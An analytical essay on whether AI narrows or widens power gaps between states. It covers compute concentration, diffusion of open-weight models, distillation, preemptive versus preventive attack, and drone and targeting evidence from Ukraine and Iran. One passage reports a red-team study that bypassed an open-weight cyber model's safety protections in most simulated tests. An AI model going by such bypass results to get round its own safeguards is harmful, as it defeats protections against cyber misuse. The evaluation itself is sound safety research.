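# Does AI level power between states or reinforce their arms races?

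## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how states fight, gather intelligence and produce wealth. Scholars of international security disagree about how it will affect the distribution of power among states. Some expect AI to be a leveller, a technology that narrows the power gap between stronger and weaker states. Others expect it to increase the strongest states' advantages and give rivals new reasons to arm or even attack one another.

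The war in Ukraine illustrates the first view. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and machines hold a growing part of its front line (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*). Dozens of Ukrainian units fly an autonomous drone from firms run by the entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk. He told NPR (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026) that far superior capabilities give a side "an asymmetric advantage" and can make it "10,000 times more effective". Azhnyuk sells such drones, and his figure is not a measurement. Russia, the stronger side, also flies AI-enabled drones.

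The second view draws on the distribution of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. According to the research group Epoch AI, the United States housed about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had very little. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Such resources let a country's firms build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, at a cost that few others could bear. The American lead is vulnerable, however, because it depends on manufacturing abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single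 Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

### Whose power, compared with whose

Whether AI levels power depends on which actors are compared, because it can narrow one gap while widening another. The word "leveller" covers at least three gaps: between the United States and China, between those two and all other states, and between states and armed groups such as insurgents or terrorists.

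Ukraine shows how easily the comparisons can be confused. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* places the United States and China far ahead of all other countries in AI development, including Ukraine and Russia. Cheap drones can therefore narrow the military gap between Ukraine and Russia without bringing either closer to the United States in compute.

*What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that two of the gaps will move in opposite directions. It describes AI competition as a layer on top of existing power structures. Chips, large AI companies and strong computer science departments are concentrated in the existing superpowers, so a middle power (a state with real industry and armed forces but no frontier AI developer or full chip supply of its own) has little chance of using AI to join them. The commentary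 cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that China's productivity gain from AI could be as much as 9.4 times Latin America's. But it also suggests that AI might greatly strengthen armed groups by helping them write malicious code or develop biological weapons, and by giving them a cheap substitute for guided munitions.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar view of armed groups in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He worries mainly that individuals and small groups will gain access to weapons of mass destruction, and less that one great power will use AI to conquer another. If Fearon is right, the strongest states would become somewhat less safe without any weaker state gaining power relative to them.

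The compute figures for 2025 give the United States about five times as much as China, but compute is an input that armies can use well or badly. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might even be content to let American firms lead, then copy their results and try to use them more effectively.

### Horowitz's conditional argument

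Much of this debate follows an early paper by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it improves many other technologies and is not itself a weapon. If so, its effect on the balance of power depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from the states that first have it to others. The faster the diffusion, the shorter the first-mover advantage, which is the benefit a state gains, and may keep, by having a technology before its rivals.

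To judge how quickly AI will spread among militaries, Horowitz adapted adoption capacity theory, his earlier theory of military innovation. In this theory, the speed depends on how much a new capability costs, whether commercial firms develop the same technology, and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it.

If the algorithms armies need closely resemble civilian ones, companies will spread the technology in pursuit of profit, competitors will copy it, and developers who publish their code will speed the process. Horowitz compares this to the railway, which let nineteenth-century armies mass troops quickly but gave no country a lasting edge, because merchants everywhere wanted fast freight and dense networks followed. If AI spreads the same way, it could narrow the military gap between the United States and China, and between other states. With equipment of similar quality, advantage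 would come from numbers and from skill in use. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won in France because it combined them better.

If the most valuable military AI instead has no civilian counterpart, rivals would have to steal or reinvent it, as they have had to do with stealth aircraft. Horowitz's example of such AI is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has obvious civilian uses, may need special protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. The leading powers would gain in this case, and Horowitz expected upheaval among them but not "a broader leveling of the military playing field".

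Compute complicates the division. Horowitz warned that if its cost excluded all but the wealthiest companies and countries, advanced AI could help the rich get richer. That is close to what has happened with frontier models. They are commercial products, which in Horowitz's scheme favours diffusion, but they require hardware that a handful of firms own, which slows it. States can partly get around this obstacle with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a state can use a model it could not have built.

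Having a technology still does not guarantee an advantage. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield, which changed naval warfare. Horowitz thought the United States ran a similar risk with AI, and that a Chinese military more willing to use battle-management software might shift power in the Asia-Pacific region.

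AI can level power between states even as they compete to arm themselves (many call this an arms race, though scholars dispute the label). If AI spreads slowly, states will fear falling too far behind to catch up, and if it spreads quickly, they will have to keep investing just to keep up. Governments may also assume the worst about one another, because progress in software is harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction.

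### Security dilemmas, offence and defence, and retaliation

Horowitz describes a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state might buy autonomous drones to guard its border. Its neighbour cannot tell from the outside whether the drones' software would also support an invasion, so it buys drones of its own, and both states have spent money without feeling safer.

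How dangerous this becomes depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending at the same cost. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) quotes the political scientist George Quester, who gave rough figures for this balance. Where technology favours defence, an attacker may need three or five times the defender's strength to break through, but where it favours offence, an attacker may need no superiority, and whichever side moves first can win. Quester thought the second situation was the worst for peace, because each side's fear increases the other's.

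The same weapon can help attackers or defenders. Horowitz points to the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it contributed to the trench stalemate of the First World War. Cheap autonomous drones could help a defender hold a line or help an attacker overwhelm one, and we cannot infer from the current war in Ukraine which effect will dominate elsewhere.

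Among nuclear powers, second-strike capability matters most. It means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Missile submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide it, because an attacker has trouble finding them all. A state confident in such forces has little reason to fire early in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that AI might weaken that confidence, because algorithms could combine data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors quickly enough to track the hidden forces.

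### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. A preventive attack is one it makes because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, though no strike is imminent. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, the preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later.

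Governments have reasons to blur preemption and prevention, because preemption sounds defensive and has better standing in law. The classic legal test dates from the *Caroline* affair, an 1837 clash on the US-Canadian border. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 nevertheless used "preemptive" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent. Israel's strike on Iran in 2025 caused the same confusion. Many officials and journalists called it preemptive, but 36th Parallel's *Preventive versus pre-emptive strikes* (2025) argued that Iran had not been about to attack and that the aim was to set back its nuclear programme.

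The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt asked United Nations troops to leave the Sinai peninsula, moved at least 50,000 soldiers there and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June the Israeli air force attacked bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80% of those countries' warplanes on the ground. RAND treats this as the archetype of a preemptive attack. The philosopher Michael Walzer also uses the weeks before the war as a central case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but his standard is looser than Webster's. He looks for current signs of hostile intent, actual preparation for war and a danger that is already growing, even if the threatened state still has time to choose what to do.

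Kurtulus disputes that Israel's 1967 strike was preemptive. He counts an attack as preemptive only if there is an acute crisis with both armed forces on high alert, both sides have offensive weapons that are vulnerable to attack, and the two are roughly equal in offensive strength. He finds rough equality and aircraft on alert in 1967, but he also finds that the crisis had eased after 23 May, when Israel's cabinet postponed military action and diplomacy began, and that Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable to an Arab first strike. RAND defines preemption by what the attacker believes, whereas Kurtulus wants material conditions that outsiders can check, because leaders may misjudge a threat or invent one. If Israel's leaders sincerely expected an attack, the strike was preemptive by RAND's definition but not by his.

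The standard preventive case is Israel's raid of 7 June 1981 on the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The raid, by fourteen jets, destroyed the reactor before its operators had loaded the French uranium fuel. *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* (Ruys, 2018) records that, by Israel's own account, Iraq could not have obtained nuclear weapons before 1985. Strategists readily classify the raid as preventive. The argument at the time was about its legality, and one delegate told the United Nations Security Council that nobody disputed the facts, only Israel's claim of self-defence. The Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. France and the International Atomic Energy Agency also rejected Israel's premise that the reactor served a weapons programme. Most lawyers, including those who accept that a state may sometimes act before it is attacked, rejected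 the claim of self-defence because they saw no imminent threat.

Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. If that premise is right, Israel did face a deadline, but it came from Israel's shrinking opportunity to strike rather than from an approaching Iraqi attack. A state that saw a rival about to finish a decisive AI project could feel the same urgency, but an attack on that project would still be preventive.

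Writers on AI often call preventive attacks "preemptive". In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon discusses "preemptive attacks" against a rival that might gain dominance through advanced AI, while Mueller calls the same kind of action preventive. Mueller's usage fits the definitions better, because the attacker fears what the rival will become. Such fears stem from a commitment problem, in that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. AI could also lead to preemption in the strict sense, most plausibly in a crisis between nuclear powers in which one side thinks its missiles have become easy to find. RAND treats prevention and preemption as ends of a continuum, which allows for mixed cases.

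### Claims about today's AI and claims about AGI

Some of these arguments concern AI that exists now, and others depend on systems that haven't been built yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could plan an army's supply routes, write the software to manage them and negotiate the contracts, each as well as a competent professional. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines AGI similarly. Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself without human help, and much of the expectation of explosive growth depends on that ability.

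Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might, for example, design in a week a missile defence that human engineers have failed to achieve in decades. Fearon regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as "more of a placeholder than a definition", and prefers to ask what such a system still could not do.

The claims that cheap autonomous weapons help weaker armies and that compute favours the United States are both about present technology. Horowitz confined his argument to narrow AI, which performs specific tasks. Such claims can be tested against evidence from wars, markets and military exercises. The fear of stronger armed groups applies both now and after AGI, since Fearon expects AGI to worsen a trend that has already begun. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles does not require AGI, but reliably destroying all of a rival's nuclear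 forces in a strike would be far harder. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could guarantee success, because no one could rehearse the operation and the defender could adapt in many ways.

AGI or superintelligence matters most to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would get so far ahead before others caught up. CNAS assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and concludes that whoever owns it would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. These are reasoned judgements about a technology that no state has yet used in this way, so they deserve less confidence than findings from a war.

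The prospect of such a lead is also the strongest motive for a preventive attack on AI development. It underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. But a government could attack before a rival reached AGI. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress matter more than the progress itself, so a government could strike a project that was years from success or would never have succeeded.

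## How AI capability spreads from leading states to others

Horowitz argues that how fast AI spreads determines whether it levels power between states. For publicly sold models, followers currently match a leader's results within months. But what they gain depends on whether they download a finished model, copy published ideas, train on a stronger model's answers, steal files, hire people or wait for prices to fall.

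### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, followers can keep their queries private and adapt the model with further training, and the developer cannot take it back. But the weights alone do not give followers the means to build the next model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A state that relies on such models must therefore wait for its supplier's next release.

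Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of test scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. A government with access to unreleased models could therefore be further ahead than these figures suggest.

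The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on its own general index, open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. They are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, bases its estimate of six to seven months on tests in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was the strongest open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

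Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's best level. Military planners need the forward-looking figure, but it depends on guesses about compute, talent and future growth.

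### DeepSeek's R1 and what followed

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had spent only $6 million and used 2,000 chips, while OpenAI had reportedly used 16,000 for its latest model. Investors sold AI shares, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, written that spring, explains that the $6 million covered only the marginal cost of training, not chips, data centres or researchers' salaries. DeepSeek also depended on chips from the American firm Nvidia, including some bought before US export restrictions.

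R1 still took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Analysts disagree about how close R1 came to the frontier. It was 130 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure, compared with 71 days for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in 2024. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. Differences of a month or two between published estimates of the lag may therefore reflect the choice of test.

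DeepSeek's R1 also led several other Chinese laboratories to publish their models' weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened one of its own. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August, but all its entries for 2026 are Chinese. Since the strongest open-weight models now come from China, many other states depend on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

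### Published research, staff and espionage

Followers learn from published research which methods work, and sometimes the news that something is possible is enough to make them try. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

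Followers still have to pay for experiments and training. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leading laboratories also learn from followers by reading their papers and studying their open models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a published technique makes everyone's training twice as efficient, all three companies gain, but Anthropic's advantage in compute is still more than tenfold.

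Researchers who change employers take with them practical knowledge that papers omit. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, for example. But leading companies can attract more people than they lose. Epoch AI estimates that these companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), cites an estimate that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can build and advance frontier models. Training such a person takes about a decade, and Späth considers talent the most durable advantage in AI. China reportedly restricts foreign travel by people who do advanced AI work.

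States can use espionage to get what developers do not publish. A state that stole a closed model's weights would have the finished model without waiting for an open release, and stolen training code or experimental records could save it months of trial and error. It would still need chips to run the model and people who could improve it.

Chipmaking machinery is harder to copy than files. The Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all the machines that print circuits onto chips. According to Späth, a team of former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's most advanced type of machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. As of June 2026, it was unclear whether their version fully worked.

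### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student gains abilities that the teacher's developer developed through expensive experiments. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works.

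How well distillation works depends on the student model's size. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Among models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A model usually has to practise by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower must build the practice environments and pay for that training. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but probably cannot remove it.

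OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about attempts to distil their models. Späth doubts that they can reliably prevent distillation on a large scale. Customers must be able to ask questions for the product to be useful, and each answer could be used to train another model.

### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. A ministry with a million such questions would have paid about $300,000 to use o3 and $400 to use Luna.

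The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter. At that rate, a state that waited six months would save almost nine-tenths of the cost. Two years later, the price falls about half as fast. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks only approximate what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader, commented on their article that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the price drop may come from subsidy rather than technical progress.

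Low prices let poorer states use abilities that only rich buyers could afford a year or two earlier. Some of those abilities do not require a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

However, a state that buys cheap access to a model from a foreign company does not control the model, and the company can end that access. Richer states also benefit from lower prices. A state that spends ten times as much as another on AI still buys ten times as much after prices halve. Similarly, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that cheap open models threaten frontier developers less than they might seem to, because the developers' own models are rapidly becoming cheaper at each level of performance.

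### What could stop followers catching up

Späth compares the gap between closed and open models to a rubber band. Leading laboratories stretch it by investing heavily, and open models then close most of it within three to six months. He calls this "the great equalizer, for now", because it gives states outside the United States and China access to nearly the best AI. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes "a state of perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. Späth stresses that the pattern has held in recent years but is not guaranteed to continue. If open models could no longer catch up through distillation, states that had built their plans on them would fall behind.

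Developers could also stop publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, diffusion would slow but continue, because states could still use other developers' open models. On Raschka's December figures, a state that used the best American open-weight model would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

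A developer can also limit who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders of computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders therefore could not collect its answers to train their own models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

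In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). By September Anthropic judged that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete attacks. Defenders therefore had a head start of about five months under the restricted release of Mythos Preview. It is hard to tell how much of that time came from the restriction, because we do not know how quickly Zhipu AI would have caught up with access to the model.

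Zhipu AI also delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 and gave it first to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The company announced the model in mid-August and had released it by late September. It said it had added several layers of protection, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, has an interest in the comparison. Even so, users who hold a model's weights can modify it, so a developer has much less control over how they use it than it has over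 customers who use the model through its own service.

Governments could restrict the export of models, as they already do with chips. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. American rules on releasing weights would do little to stop companies in China from publishing models, so a lasting barrier would probably need the Chinese government's agreement. Restrictions could keep the next model from spreading, but copies of earlier ones are already on computers around the world.

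### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grows. Suppose a single number measures capability and multiplies by *g* every year. A follower *m* months behind has the capability the leader had *m* months ago, so the leader's capability is *g* to the power of *m*/12 times the follower's. If capability triples every year and the lag is three months, the factor is 3 to the power of 0.25, or about 1.3.

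| Growth in a year | Leader's advantage at a 3-month lag | Leader's advantage at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |

If growth is steady, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but the absolute difference increases. With threefold annual growth and a three-month lag, the follower is at 76 when the leader is at 100. A year later they are at 228 and 300, and the difference has grown from 24 to 72. If growth accelerates from threefold to tenfold a year, the ratio also rises, from 1.3 to 1.8, even though the follower is still three months behind.

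Real capability has no single unit, but Mozilla makes a similar calculation with the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If closed models can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, open models can complete tasks that take about seven.

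Mozilla also estimates that task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's general index gives less reason to expect this, since the estimated lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Späth reports that the capability gap widened between 2024 and 2025, but that open models needed less time to catch up than in early 2024. Faster growth at the frontier could explain both changes.

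Leading developers may also widen their lead by using AI in their own research. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered the benefit perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and expected it to become so within a few years. Companies with more compute would gain the most, because they can run more copies of the best models. If AGI made capability grow tenfold every three months, a follower three months behind would face an opponent ten times as capable. Today's lags are therefore a poor guide to how safe second place would be after AGI.

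### What a lag of months means for military power

Many military tasks don't require the most capable model. Once software can reliably find a tank in a satellite photograph, a better model adds little. Späth argues that states can get the AI they need for targeting, logistics and autonomous systems without building frontier models of their own. A model that is three months newer may also make no difference to an army still learning to use the previous one.

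The lag matters more when two sides' systems compete directly. A state with the better hacking model can search for flaws in its rival's networks before the rival's defenders have a comparable tool, and it can fix its own networks first. Project Glasswing gave its members that kind of head start. But a follower can do harm with an older model if its target is slow to install fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

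Späth's claim that most states can get sufficient AI therefore depends on the opponent. An open-weight model may suffice against a neighbour that uses the same one, but not against a state with a better model and the compute to run many more copies of it. Späth also describes the contest between the United States and China as "first-past-the-post", with lasting losses for whichever comes second. But he documents repeated catching up, which fits that description poorly unless a future leader can use its lead to accelerate and stay ahead.

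An army also needs much that a model's weights don't provide. Späth notes that states usually have to train an open model further for local conditions and their intended task. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, lets more than 100 allied companies train AI on over two million hours of drone footage from combat. A state that downloads a general model gets none of that footage, and it still needs engineers, secure networks and officers who know when to trust the results.

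An open release gives the same model to everyone, including a weak state's enemies. If two neighbours both download Kimi K3.1 Pro, neither gets an advantage over the other from the model itself. A weak state gains on a strong one mainly where the model replaces something that only the strong state could afford, such as thousands of translators and image analysts.

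## What recent wars show about AI and weaker states

The war in Ukraine and the war on Iran that began in February 2026 show how AI performs outside benchmarks. In Ukraine, the weaker side has used AI against an enemy that also has it, while in Iran the strongest military in the world used AI against a much weaker one.

### AI and cheap airframes in Ukraine

Cheap drones transformed the fighting in Ukraine before AI did much to guide them. After a visit in 2024, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people piloted most of the drones remotely. Both armies jam heavily, and these drones are useless once jamming cuts the link to their pilots.

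AI helps most when a drone loses the link to its pilot. Software on the drone can lock on to a target and steer the last stretch of the flight. Where jamming blocks satellite signals, it can also help the drone navigate by matching the camera's view to stored images of the ground. Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. It carries a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the final phase of its attack, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Ukraine has a comparable drone, the Bumblebee, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, reports that Bumblebees had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and thousands more since.

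AI also sorts intelligence. In 2024, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Flagged targets are not necessarily hit, and the system may flag the same vehicle several times. But few armies could afford enough analysts to watch that much video, so here the software does help a weaker state narrow the gap with a stronger one.

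It is hard to say how much AI adds to what cheap airframes already do, because published counts of flights and strikes combine the effects of the airframe, the pilot and the software. To isolate the software's effect, we would need hit rates for the same drone, under the same jamming, with the software on and off. Kempkey and colleagues note that neither side has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, so the war has tested AI mainly as an aid to people.

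Both armies relied on other countries for drones or their parts. Russia smuggled the American Nvidia computers in its Lancet drones past sanctions, and China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. A British minister said Britain's drone deliveries to Ukraine grew from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. Ukraine also has Brave1, a government programme that moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and engineers who update software close to the front. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of these methods, but not the public donations and tolerance of risk that come from fighting for survival. A weak state without Ukraine's engineers and foreign backers is therefore likely to gain less from the same software.

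### What a drone costs and what it costs to stop

Analysts often judge cheap weapons by the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. If each interceptor costs *I* and hits with probability *p*, a defender that fires them one at a time until one hits spends *I*/*p* on average. For a drone that costs *D*, the ratio is *I*/(*pD*). A ratio above one means the defender spends more than the attacker.

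Ruzic puts the price of a Lancet at $30,000 to $35,000. Interceptors range from small drones that cost a few thousand dollars to missiles that cost several million. If a missile costs $4 million and hits 80% of the time, stopping a $35,000 Lancet costs $5 million on average, about 143 times the Lancet's price. If the defender instead uses a $5,000 interceptor drone that hits half the time, the average cost is $10,000, about 30% of the Lancet's price. A cheap interceptor can therefore eliminate the attacker's cost advantage, and AI that helps small drones hit moving targets could help the defender get one.

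The cost ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Firing a $1 million missile at a Lancet makes sense if it saves a $3 million gun, but a defender that does so every day may run out of money or missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. A state with ten times its enemy's budget can tolerate a ratio of ten, so high ratios hurt weak defenders most, though people usually cite them as a problem for strong ones.

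Ruzic cites open-source trackers that documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024. At the prices he gives, those drones cost $84 million to $98 million, roughly as much as three American MQ-9 Reaper drones. Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. At that rate it would spend at most $45,000 per hit, while the guns, radars and air-defence launchers they target often cost several million dollars each. If each hit destroyed a $3 million gun, Russia would destroy about $67 worth of equipment for every dollar it spent. If only one Lancet in five destroyed such a gun, the figure would still be about $17.

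These figures probably overstate the Lancet's cost-effectiveness. The hit rate is Russia's own claim, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy prevents outsiders from verifying how often the drones fail. Trackers can count only strikes that leave public evidence, and an army has little reason to publicise its misses. A hit may also damage a vehicle without destroying it, or land on a decoy. The price of a Lancet excludes the cost of the reconnaissance that finds its target. When a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in January 2026, other drones had supplied the coordinates.

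Ruzic argues that sanctions and scarcity pushed Russia to build cheaply and improve its weapons in weeks, while Western programmes typically take five to ten years. He compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 per target, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. This comparison assumes that the munition never misses and that all targets are equally valuable, and it ignores the value of the Reaper's surveillance. Russia's Lancet munition is also a poor example of a weapon that levels power between states, because Russia is the stronger side in this war. It supports Ruzic's case only if we compare Russia with the richer countries that arm Ukraine.

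### American targeting in Iran

By mid-April 2026 the US military had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). AI tools combined intelligence from different sources and helped rank targets and build strike packages, the sets of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack. They did some of the staff work that limits how many attacks a headquarters can plan in a day.

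Ukraine's Avengers system flagged nearly as many Russian targets in a week as the United States struck in Iran in about six weeks. The targets differ, since one may be a truck and another a missile base, but the comparison suggests that software can find far more targets than most armies can hit. The United States had the aircraft, bombs and satellites to act on what its software produced. A weak state with the same software and no air force would have had a list of targets but little means of striking them. In Iran, AI therefore made the stronger side's existing weapons and satellites more valuable.

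We can't tell from the total how many targets the United States would have struck without AI, or how many of them mattered. Striking faster also leads to more mistakes. If 1% of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong place, that would be 130 strikes, each of which might kill civilians and reduce support for the attacker. CNAS warns that large language models fail in unfamiliar ways and that enemies can hack or manipulate them.

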